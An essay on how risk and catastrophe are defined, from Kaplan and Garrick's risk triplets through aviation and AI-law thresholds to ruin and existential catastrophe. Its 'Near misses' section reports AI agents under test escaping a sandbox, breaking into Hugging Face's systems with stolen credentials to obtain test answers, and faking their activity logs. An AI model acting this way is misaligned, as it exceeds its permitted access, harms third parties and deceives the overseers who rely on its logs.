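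Kaplan and Garrick proposed a way to measure confidence, which seems too vague to have a value with three decimal places. Suppose a basket contains 1,000 coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, and someone mixes them thoroughly and draws one blindfolded. Anyone who understands the arrangement has some degree of confidence that the number will be 632 or less, and they call that degree "probability 0.632". If a friend gives her horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow, she is exactly as confident in the horse as in drawing one of those 632 coupons. Her listener knows what she means even though the race will take place only once. The draws can be repeated, but they serve only to calibrate the scale, much as a standard weight calibrates a balance.

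The method also works for human extinction. Someone who gives extinction this century a probability of 1 in 1,000 is as confident that it will happen as they are that a blindfolded person will draw coupon number 1 from a basket of 1,000. Smaller probabilities require a larger basket, and the comparison becomes harder. Few people can tell whether their confidence matches one coupon in a million or one in ten million.

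The Society for Risk Analysis (2018) glossary gives this reading of probability, with balls in an urn instead of coupons, and another based on betting. In the betting version, the probability of an event is the price at which someone would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit if the event occurs. This works for a horse race but not for extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings. A sensible buyer would therefore pay nothing for the ticket, however likely she thought extinction was. The basket version avoids this problem by comparing degrees of confidence directly, without a payment.

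### Frequency, probability, and probability of frequency

Kaplan describes three formats for the likelihood in a triplet and illustrates them with animals given a dose of some substance. If researchers dose a group of animals and count how many fall ill, they can report a frequency. If they are about to dose a single animal, they can report a probability, meaning their confidence that it will fall ill. They can also ask what fraction of a whole population would fall ill if every animal received the dose. That fraction is a frequency, but nobody has measured it, so they draw a curve showing how confident they are in each possible value. Kaplan calls this format the probability of frequency.

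He considered this last format the most general and the most useful. In the full version of the definition, a curve *pᵢ*(*φᵢ*) over the possible frequencies *φᵢ* of each scenario replaces the single number *pᵢ*:

*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*(*φᵢ*), *xᵢ*)}.

(If the damage is also uncertain, it can have its own curve.) The analyst then draws a family of risk curves instead of one. If the curve labelled 90 per cent has a height of one in 10,000 at 500 deaths, she is 90 per cent confident that accidents killing at least 500 people happen no more often than that.

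Two coins show why a curve over frequencies is more informative than a single probability. People have tossed the first coin thousands of times, and it lands heads half the time. The second has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both, but over 10,000 tosses the first coin will land heads about half the time, and the second will land heads either every time or never. The probability for the next toss is the average of the curve, ∫*φ* *p*(*φ*) d*φ*, and different curves can have the same average.

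For a single event such as a mission to Mars, Kaplan uses a plain probability. He also allows a frequency wherever someone can imagine repeated trials. This is easy for a reactor, since one can imagine running the same design for millions of years, but much harder for the Cuban missile crisis. If every imagined repetition is identical, including Khrushchev's thoughts, the crisis may end the same way every time, which would make the frequency of war 0 or 1. If some conditions vary, someone has to specify which, and different choices will give different frequencies. Until those conditions are specified, "how often such a crisis leads to war" is as unclear as "civilisation collapses".

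A plain probability suits an event that may happen only once better than a frequency does, because it doesn't require imagined repetitions. Aven reached a similar view about a liquefied natural gas plant near Stavanger, Norway. Analysts who introduce frequencies there have to construct an infinite population of similar situations, and he saw no benefit that would justify the added complexity.

### Clear numbers without good reasons

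Comparing a probability with a basket of coupons explains what the number means, but not whether anyone should believe it. If one forecaster puts the probability of extinction this century at 1 in 10 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, both estimates are clear, but the comparison gives no reason to prefer either.

Kaplan's answer was that the evidence should decide. He and Garrick quoted the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two reasoners with the same total background of knowledge must assign the same probabilities. Kaplan therefore advised analysts never to ask experts for their opinions. They should ask for evidence, draw up a list that the whole group accepts, and apply Bayes' theorem to each item:

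*p*(*A* | *E*) = *p*(*A*) × *p*(*E* | *A*) / *p*(*E*).

Here *p*(*A*) is the confidence in a hypothesis *A* before learning the evidence *E*, and *p*(*A* | *E*) is the confidence afterwards. Confidence rises if *E* was more likely if *A* is true than it was overall. The theorem revises a starting probability but does not supply one. When there is plenty of evidence, different reasonable starting probabilities lead to nearly the same result, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, the result may depend mostly on the starting probability.

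People may also disagree about whose evidence counts. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching inside was not risky, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was. Kaplan and Garrick concluded that risk is relative to the observer. Most people would probably say instead that the man was in danger and did not know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the opposite example, in which someone does not know whether a harmless grass snake is poisonous. That person is uncertain but, in ordinary speech, runs no risk of being poisoned. Kaplan and Garrick's usage can still be clear if anyone who states a probability also states the evidence behind it.

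### Scenarios nobody has thought of

Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* objected that the number of possible scenarios is infinite but any list of them is finite, so the reader should worry about the missing ones. Kaplan and Garrick considered this objection. Weinberg had the same doubt about failure trees, and the fire that a candle started at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant supported it. Hansson also concludes that analysts cannot determine the total risk of a complex technology by listing scenarios.

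This is a problem for the definition as well as for the people who apply it. In 1981 Kaplan and Garrick described the risk as the table of all the scenarios "we can think of". Taken literally, this means an analyst can reduce a risk by forgetting a scenario. In his later talk Kaplan required a complete set of triplets, "or at least all the important ones". But then nobody can be sure they have stated the risk of a reactor, because an important scenario may be missing. Paté-Cornell asks for a set as complete as knowledge of the problem allows, which is a sensible instruction to analysts, but an important scenario may still be missing.

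Kaplan and Garrick tried to solve the problem of missing scenarios by adding a line to the table, called "other", for every scenario the analyst has not listed. This makes the list complete by definition. They admitted that it looks like a trick, but argued that it turns an emotional question into one about probability. There is also always some evidence about that probability, because none of the missing scenarios has happened yet. If one had, the analyst would have listed it. The analyst can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much weight this evidence deserves.

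Like the record of core melts, a record without unlisted accidents is weak evidence about their rate when they are very rare. Reactors of one type have a 95 per cent chance of running for a total of 500 reactor-years without an unlisted accident if such accidents happen once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a 99.95 per cent chance if they happen once in a million. Such a record therefore hardly helps an analyst choose between the two rates. If she began 90 per cent confident in the higher rate, she should still be almost 90 per cent confident, and a colleague who began at 10 per cent should still be close to 10. They disagree almost as much as before, though both have applied the theorem correctly to the same record. Jaynes would say that they must have started with different background knowledge, but they would still not know which starting point was right.

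The analyst also needs a damage figure for the "other" line, but nobody can say how many people an undescribed accident would kill. The missing scenarios might include anything from small fires to the worst possible accident, so the analyst doesn't know where to put them on the risk curve. This uncertainty matters most at the far right of the curve, where the catastrophes are.

Kaplan and Garrick also replied that anyone who rejects reactors must choose something else, and a risk analysis of that alternative will be incomplete too. This is a good answer to a critic who would reject any incomplete analysis, but the missing scenarios may be more worrying for some choices than for others. Hansson compares building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark with introducing a new species of earthworm that would replace the common one. Building the bridge might lead to nuclear war through some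 unforeseeable chain of events, but so might deciding not to build it. With the earthworm, most of the unknown dangers come from introducing it.

Hansson suggests taking unknown dangers more seriously when they are lopsided in this way, when their cause is new, when its effects have no clear limit in space or time, and when it disturbs a complex system such as the climate. But he does not think people should act on every fear of this kind. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might convert all the natural water on Earth and destroy all life. Polywater turned out not to exist, and scientists might never have learned this if they had heeded the warning and stopped their experiments. His four tests are informal, and he does not think probability theory or any other exact method can replace them.

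### Stating the assumptions

Probability is an imperfect tool for expressing uncertainty, so Aven wants a description of risk to include what the probability leaves out. He defines a risk as possible events (*A*), their consequences (*C*) and the uncertainty about both (*U*). To describe it, an analyst gives all three, along with a probability (*P*) and the background knowledge (*K*) she relied on, including her assumptions.

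One of his examples concerns divers on offshore oil projects. An analyst in the 1970s who saw no strong sign of danger might have given a diver a 1 per cent probability of developing health problems over the next 30 years. Many divers did develop severe problems. The 1 per cent figure could have fairly summarised what the analyst knew, but the divers could not have learned from it how little anyone understood about the effects of their work.

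A risk estimate can depend heavily on one assumption, as it did for the gas plant near Stavanger. The analysts assumed that if a passing ship struck a tanker at the quay, the escaping gas would ignite at once, so they did not study whether a gas cloud could drift towards the public. Aven reports a criticism by Vinnem, who could find no explanation of how such cold, heavy gas would ignite that way. A later study using the detailed engineering raised the estimated frequency of accidents killing at least 100 people by a factor of 56. The main report on the plant's risk did not mention uncertainty.

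Kaplan and Garrick would not have defended that report. They already held that a probability depends on the analyst's whole background knowledge, so Aven's main practical addition is to require her to write the assumptions down next to the number. This matters most for an event with no record, because the assumptions may then be most of what she has. However, Aven's descriptions are harder to compare, because written assumptions usually can't be ranked the way probabilities can.

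### How people use the word now

A new Society for Risk Analysis committee, led by Aven, began work on a glossary in 2014, and the society's council approved it the following year. The committee thought it unrealistic to expect agreement on a single set of definitions, so it offered seven general definitions of risk, ranging from "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" to the severity of consequences and uncertainty about them. It put ways of measuring risk in a separate list and said that none of them is risk itself. Kaplan and Garrick's triplets are now on that list, as is expected loss, which the committee thought informative for large populations and individual risk "but not otherwise".

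This separation avoids Gillies's objection to Bridgman, because people can still ask whether expected loss is a good measure of risk. But a reader can't tell from seven definitions which one an author is using, so authors still need to explain what they mean, as the old committee requested.

ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", as quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk*, and the effect can be good or bad. Kaplan and Garrick had described an heir who does not yet know whether he will receive one million dollars or two, and thought he faced uncertainty but hardly a risk. Under the standard, he does face a risk if the amount affects his objectives.

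Recent work defines risk in several ways. Keese (2025), in *Expanding the Uncertainty Toolkit for Risk Analysis*, reports that the relation between uncertainty and risk is still disputed. Paté-Cornell defines risk as uncertainty about undesirable events and their consequences, but adds that it can simply be the probability that a system fails. According to *On the gap between theory and practice in defining and understanding risk*, practitioners use definitions of every type, many of them decades old. Aven (2026), in *Conceptualizing and characterizing risk*, finds that economists commonly rely on expected values, variance and objective probability distributions, and urges them to also consider the strength of their knowledge and possible surprises.

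Some analysts seem to agree with him. Thekdi and Aven (2025), in *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects*, asked risk analysts to judge several ways of describing a risk. The descriptions they judged most appropriate mentioned uncertainty and the strength of the underlying knowledge as well as probabilities. This is evidence of which descriptions analysts prefer, but it doesn't show that these descriptions help them make better decisions.

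*Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) says the triplet remains the general definition of risk in engineering, but calls it "necessary but incomplete". The paper would add who bears the harm, how it is spread over time, and whether the people exposed to it had any say. Much of this could be included in the triplet's description of consequences, since Kaplan and Garrick allowed damage to have several parts. Consent could not be included this way, because two disasters can have identical effects even if only one set of victims accepted the danger.

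Their remaining addition is harder to fit into a triplet. For some technologies (their main example is artificial intelligence), nobody may yet be able to list the kinds of harm that matter. An analyst can represent an uncertain probability as a curve over its possible values, but she cannot draw a risk curve until she has decided what harm to measure on the horizontal axis.

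## How much harm makes an outcome a catastrophe?

An analyst who has chosen a kind of harm to measure, such as deaths, can draw a risk curve that runs from minor accidents to the end of humanity. The curve doesn't show where catastrophes begin, so most people who need a cutoff pick an amount of harm and call every outcome above it a catastrophe. This is a threshold definition, like the emergency planner's "10 million deaths". The thresholds people have chosen range from a single death to 2 billion.

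### Where scholars draw the line

Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), gave only a rough threshold. They thought that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage was too small to be a global catastrophe, and that one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage was large enough. They left everything in between undecided. Aird (2020), in *Collection of some definitions of global catastrophic risks (GCRs)*, gives the same two death tolls and notes that the term has no sharp definition. (When Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett summarised the book in 2018, they put the money range ten times lower, at $1 billion to $1 trillion.)

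Other scholars set the threshold as a share of the world's population. Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2016) chose 10 per cent, and Atkinson (1999) chose 25 per cent. Timothy Maher and Baum (2013), and Baum and Itsuki Handoh (2014), used no number and defined a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds civilisation's resilience and causes civilisation to collapse.

| Authors | Threshold | Deaths, with 8 billion people alive |
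|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or $10 billion and $10 trillion of damage | 10,000 to 10 million |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | 10 per cent of humanity | 800 million |
| Atkinson | 25 per cent of humanity | 2 billion |
| Maher and Baum; Baum and Handoh | Harm beyond civilisation's capacity to recover | No fixed number |

A pandemic that killed 100 million people would be a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's definition, but its death toll would be only an eighth of the 10 per cent threshold. Under the last definition, whether it was a catastrophe would depend on what the survivors could still do. That is probably closer to what worries people about such a pandemic, but the word "collapse" is unclear, and it might take a century to find out whether civilisation had recovered.

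### Lines that somebody has to apply

Engineers certifying an aircraft need a more definite threshold than scholars do, because they must assign each possible failure to a category. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) defines a failure condition as catastrophic if it "would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane", wording that Syfert's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* reproduces. Sassofia (2024) gives almost identical European wording, with a note that a failure normally counts as catastrophic if it would prevent the aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely.

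"Multiple" is vague. The grade below "catastrophic" can include the deaths of a "relatively small number" of people besides the flight crew, so an engineer could put a failure that kills three passengers in either grade. The choice matters because the two grades carry different requirements. A catastrophic failure condition "must be extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure", according to the federal regulations reprinted on CustomsMobile. Engineers usually take "extremely improbable" to mean about once in a billion flight hours.

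The American military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), sets a much lower threshold. One death or a loss of $10 million is enough for its highest grade, "catastrophic".

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines catastrophic risk without a numerical threshold. The official text on GovInfo defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The Act required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an expert assessment of both kinds of risk. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke) describes the first assessment, which the department has since published. The loose wording caused few problems because the experts could decide what to study and there was no fine for misreading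 the definitions.

California's legislators needed a numerical threshold because their law imposes duties on companies. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than ..." or more than $1 billion of damage to property in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

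New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition almost word for word. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" instead. It covers large effects of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths, but it does set a threshold for training computation. Regulators presume that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

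AI companies also set their own thresholds. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. Some companies have been more specific about severity. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

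A company's model can cross a capability threshold before anyone is hurt, but outsiders may have trouble telling what should happen next. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had released a model without the safeguards its framework required for the "high" level of cybersecurity risk the model had reached. OpenAI disputed the claim.

### The choices behind a number

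A threshold for catastrophe can be a fixed number of deaths or a share of the population. If it is a share, the number of deaths required rises as the population grows. Atkinson's 25 per cent meant 1.5 billion deaths at the end of the 1990s, when there were about 6 billion people, and means 2 billion today. A disaster that killed 1.8 billion people would therefore have qualified then but would not now. A fixed number avoids this problem and suits someone who thinks that every death matters equally. But it treats 10 million deaths the same regardless of population size, so a share is better for judging whether society could keep working.

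A threshold that accepts either deaths or money implies an exchange rate between them. Bostrom and Ćirković's figures imply $1 million per death at both ends of their range, while SB 53's imply $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. A storm in a rich port may easily pass a dollar threshold that a famine in a poor country might not, because the famine may destroy very little property. Inflation lowers a dollar threshold in real terms every year, and at 3 per cent inflation a billion dollars loses about a quarter of its value in ten years. Drafters also have to say which losses count. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes any fall in the value of shares, since a stock market scare could otherwise wipe out a billion dollars in an afternoon without any physical damage.

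Whether a definition counts harm per incident or as a running total can matter even more. Suppose an AI system causes ten separate accidents in a year, each killing 40 people. Together they kill 400, but none meets the threshold in California's SB 53, which a single accident with 51 deaths would meet. Yet the law sets no time limit, so deaths from one incident could apparently count even if they came decades later.

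Deaths that occur long after a disaster are hard to attribute to it. If a release of radioactive material adds 60 cancers to the 10,000 that a city would have had anyway, doctors can't say which patients fell ill because of it. Attribution is also hard when deaths have several causes. If a terrorist kills 60 people with a nerve agent after an AI model gave him instructions, SB 53 excludes the case if the risk came only from information he could have found elsewhere in a substantially similar form. Under New York's law, companies can also argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. Two disasters with the same death toll can therefore be classified differently because of a dispute about causes.

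### One word for an aircraft and for humanity

How much harm counts as "catastrophic" depends on what is at stake, much as how big an animal must be to count as "large" depends on its species. A large mouse is smaller than a small elephant, but "large" has the same meaning for both. Similarly, "catastrophic" means something like "among the worst things that could happen to whatever is at stake", whether a regulation applies it to the loss of one aircraft or a paper applies it to the loss of a tenth of humanity. An aircraft designer is responsible for an aircraft and the people in it, so losing them is the worst outcome her design can have. Scholars of global risk are concerned with humanity as a whole, and a crash that kills 300 people barely changes the world's population.

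People also set the threshold according to how they use the definition. SB 53 uses it mostly to require published frameworks, assessments and reports, so legislators can set a low threshold without stopping anyone from building a model. Scholars use it to choose what to study, and a threshold of 50 deaths would require them to include serious ferry accidents.

Applying a risk standard designed for one scale of harm to another can mislead. Suppose all aircraft of one type fly a combined 10 million hours a year. If a fault brings down an aircraft once in a billion flight hours, it will do so about once a century. People accept this because the other aircraft keep flying and engineers can correct the fault. A once-in-a-century chance of human extinction would be very different, though both risks could accurately be described as "catastrophic risk, once in 100 years".

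### Is the line arbitrary?

California lowered its threshold for the number of people harmed while the bill was still before the legislature. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and by September 2025 another Assembly analysis gives it as more than 50. The money threshold stayed at $1 billion, so the implied value of a person doubled from $10 million to $20 million. New York made a similar change, and neither change followed a discovery about how large catastrophes are. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original law concerned "critical harm" to 100 or more people, and the amended one concerns "catastrophic risk" to more than 50.

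Such a line can be useful even though critics can fairly call it arbitrary. A driver at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 29, but with a speed limit of 30, drivers know how fast they may go and the police can enforce it. New York's change made its definition match California's, and companies benefit from having one definition in both states. That is a good reason for the states to use the same number, but not a reason to choose 50 over 60.

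This defence works best when a threshold decides who has to file a report. It works less well for probabilities, which can depend heavily on the threshold. Suppose that the frequency of disasters with at least *x* deaths is proportional to 1/*x*. Raising the threshold from 10 million deaths to 800 million then cuts the number of qualifying disasters by a factor of 80. A forecaster who gives a probability of 8 per cent to a disaster that kills at least 10 million people this century should give about 0.1 per cent to one that kills at least 800 million. Both figures follow from the same beliefs about the world, so if a newspaper reports her "probability of catastrophe" without the threshold, readers can't tell how worried she is.

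She can avoid this by giving probabilities for several thresholds, which means reporting a few points on Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. A legislator can't do the same, because a company either has to file a report or doesn't, though he can revisit the number later. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three SB 53 definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. "Catastrophic risk" is not among them, so the number 50 will stay unless someone makes a separate effort to change it.

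### Harm with few deaths

Suppose a small group seizes power over a continent of 500 million people in a coup that kills thirty. The new rulers watch everyone so closely that nobody can organise against them. Their regime lasts for 200 years and rarely kills anyone, because it rarely needs to. Most people would call this a catastrophe, but it doesn't come near any of the death thresholds, and it may destroy no property.

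Legislators sometimes deliberately leave out harms such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. SB 53, for example, concentrates on catastrophic risk instead (Goodwin, 2025). The European definition is broader, since a loss of fundamental rights or harm to society as a whole can count. But outsiders can't check when these harms are large enough to qualify.

Someone could try to keep both breadth and exactness by counting the years that people spend without political rights. The imaginary regime would then cause 100 billion person-years of harm. But to compare it with a pandemic, she would need to say how many of those years are as bad as one death, and people disagree about that far more than they disagree about whether someone is dead. They also disagree about which governments take away rights. If political harm counted, each party in an election might call the other's programme a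 catastrophic risk, and both could cite the definition. This is a good reason to keep a law about company reports narrow. It's a poor reason for a historian or philosopher to say that the 200-year regime was not a catastrophe. (Some authors would describe it as a loss of humanity's potential, which needs a definition of its own.)

### Near misses

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long series of actions on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It kept them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only connection to the outside was a service for fetching software. The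 models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials, among other methods, to enter Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, they were trying to get the answers to the test.

Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack and that agents faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers incidents at OpenAI and similar ones at Google, Anthropic and Meta.

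Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but at a hearing on 10 August an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". Three of the four kinds of incident the law lists require actual harm: a death, an injury, or damage on the scale of the 50-person line. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

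The faked logs look like deception of that kind, but the law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED takes this to cover OpenAI's test. A lawyer could reply that OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception. She would still have to show that the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". That would mean arguing that it raised the risk of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, though neither had happened.

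A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state had not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which is reasonable. Few people would ordinarily call the attack a catastrophe, but the events that followed suggest that it mattered. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September the governor ordered new safety rules (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general sued the company over the attack, alleging a lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

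The difficulty comes from using one threshold to decide both which outcomes a company should prevent and which events it should report to the state so that others can learn from them. When full trials are unacceptable, near misses are among the few observations available, and a rule that requires reports only after 51 casualties excludes most of them. Ziosi and colleagues, who support SB 53's general approach, say that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

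Aviation engineers avoid part of this problem by classifying a failure condition as catastrophic if it would result in multiple deaths, so they can classify a fault found on the ground before it harms anyone. This works because they know what happens to an aircraft when a given part fails. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what 700 AI agents might do after they reach the internet, so there is no agreed way to measure how close such an incident came to catastrophe.

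A legislator could instead name the event, for example "a model gained access to a computer outside its developer's systems without the owner's permission". Investigators could check whether that happened without estimating deaths. This definition would include many trivial cases and miss dangerous events that the drafters had not foreseen, but it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

### Losses that nobody can recover from

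Whether a harm is recoverable may be a better test of catastrophe than its size. A gambler who loses half his money can keep playing and perhaps win it back, but one who loses everything has to stop. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) build their account on this difference in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They call an unrecoverable loss "ruin", and they want policymakers to treat a risk of ruin to humanity or to life on Earth differently from all other risks. They argue that complete destruction is more than ten times as bad as the destruction of a tenth, because it leaves no future in which to rebuild.

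This definition sorts outcomes differently from a threshold:

| Outcome | At least 10 per cent of humanity dies in the event? | Ruin for humanity? |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 2 billion people, and the survivors rebuild within a century | Yes | No |
| People have fewer and fewer children until nobody is left, and no one dies early | No | Yes |
| A world dictatorship takes power with few deaths, and nobody can ever remove it | No | Yes, if a permanent loss of freedom counts |

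Irreversibility can't simply replace a death toll as the test of a catastrophe. A pandemic that killed 2 billion people would be a catastrophe in any ordinary sense, however well the survivors recovered. Irreversibility isn't sufficient either, since the extinction of one beetle species is irreversible but not a catastrophe. A definition must also specify whose ruin counts. Taleb and colleagues are concerned with the ruin of society as a whole and regard the harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited, so by their standards the reactor accident that worried Häfele would be terrible but would not count as ruin.

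Their main argument concerns repetition. Suppose that an action has a probability *p* of causing ruin, and that people take *n* such actions whose outcomes are independent. The chance of surviving all of them is

*S* = (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. For a risk of one in 10,000, the figures are:

| Number of actions | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99 per cent |
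| 1,000 | 90.5 per cent |
| 10,000 | 36.8 per cent |
| 100,000 | 0.0045 per cent |

Someone who considers a single action may accept its risk because it is small, and the same reasoning will lead them to accept the next one. If they never stop, ruin is practically certain. For example, if humanity faced a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about one in 23,000.

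The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the risk stays the same. Suppose that the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent now and falls steadily, halving every century, as people learn to prevent it. The yearly risks then add up to only about 0.145 over all future years, and humanity has roughly an 87 per cent chance of surviving them all. In general, the chance of surviving for ever is above zero if each yearly risk is below 1 and their sum is finite. The argument therefore shows that people can't go on taking such risks at a steady rate, but not that they must avoid every small risk of ruin.

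Taleb and colleagues go further and treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts for ever. Any chance of ruin above zero then carries an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But this makes a one-in-ten chance of ruin and a one-in-a-trillion chance equally bad, although anyone would prefer the second. It also doesn't help in choosing between options that all carry some risk of ruin. Imagine a programme to deflect asteroids that has a one-in-a-million chance of causing ruin by accident, but removes a one-in-1,000 chance of ruin from an impact. Launching the programme and abandoning it both have an infinite expected loss, although launching it is plainly safer.

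"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" anticipates the objection that its principle would forbid too much. It replies that the principle applies only to harm that could spread through the whole system, and that some risks are practically zero because the Earth has survived countless natural variations over 3 billion years. But if the harm is infinite, any probability above zero, however small, still gives an infinite expected harm. The mathematics also doesn't show which new technologies are dangerous in this way. The paper includes genetically modified crops among them, but whether that is right depends on what such crops can do to ecosystems, which is a question for biologists.

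The simplest fix is to stop treating ruin as infinitely bad and choose the option with the lowest total probability of ruin, at least where the differences are large. This rule gives the right answer about the asteroids. But it requires estimates of the probabilities, which Taleb and colleagues had hoped their approach would make unnecessary.

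## Can "existential catastrophe" be defined exactly?

People have to agree on what counts as ruin before they can compare its probabilities. Scholars who study humanity's long-term future usually call it an "existential catastrophe". The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the related term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), for a risk whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, but writers sometimes confuse the two. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a biosecurity paper that gives certain pandemics a one in 10,000 chance of "causing an existential risk". That figure is far too low if taken literally, because any global pandemic carries at least some risk of extinction. The intended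 meaning was presumably that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would cause extinction.

Deciding which outcomes count as existential catastrophes is harder. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey published in the philosophy journal *The Monist* in 2024, Greaves (2023) considers definitions based on extinction, on the value humanity actually loses, on the value it could expect to lose, and on its lost potential. She tests them against imaginary cases and revises them when they classify a case wrongly.

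### Whose extinction?

The simplest candidate counts only the extinction of the human species. But the universe will eventually be unable to support life, so humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does. Greaves therefore counts only premature extinction. She also drops the reference to the species, for a reason that Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, illustrates with a story. Over millions of years, natural selection turns people into a new species that is wiser, healthier and kinder. *Homo sapiens* is then extinct, but the outcome looks desirable. (This resembles the slowly altered descendants who made "human extinction" unclear as a case of open texture.)

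Where people live doesn't matter either. If Earth became uninhabitable but people were thriving on other planets, that would not be an existential catastrophe. But the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation would not make the loss of ours any smaller. With these changes, an existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

"Intelligent" is still vague. Torres asks how to classify a volcanic winter that kills every human but spares chimpanzees. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a commentary on Greaves's survey, Grilo (2024) argues that a new intelligent species would probably evolve after most disasters. He assumes that this would take 132 million years on average and that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. The chance that no such species appears in time is then e^(−1,000/132), or about 0.05 per cent. By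 this reasoning, an asteroid that killed every human would almost certainly not be an existential catastrophe.

Grilo bases his average on a single case, the 66 million years since the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and we can observe that case only because intelligence evolved. If the true average were 10 billion years, the chance that no new intelligent species appears would be about 90 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so even a definition based on extinction can leave people unsure whether the death of every human would count as an existential catastrophe.

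The definition is also too narrow. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the world for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. A definition based on extinction dates the catastrophe to the eruption, although most of the damage was done when the regime took over. Greaves adds a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level for ever, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support. For the rest of her survey she treats any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, as an existential catastrophe. (Cotton-Barratt and Ord still recommend saying "extinction risk" when extinction is all that someone means.)

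### Helping someone across the road

One way to include these cases is to define an existential catastrophe as any event that causes humanity to lose a large fraction of its future's value. Greaves measures that value as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This definition is ex post, meaning that whether an event qualifies depends on what actually happens afterwards.

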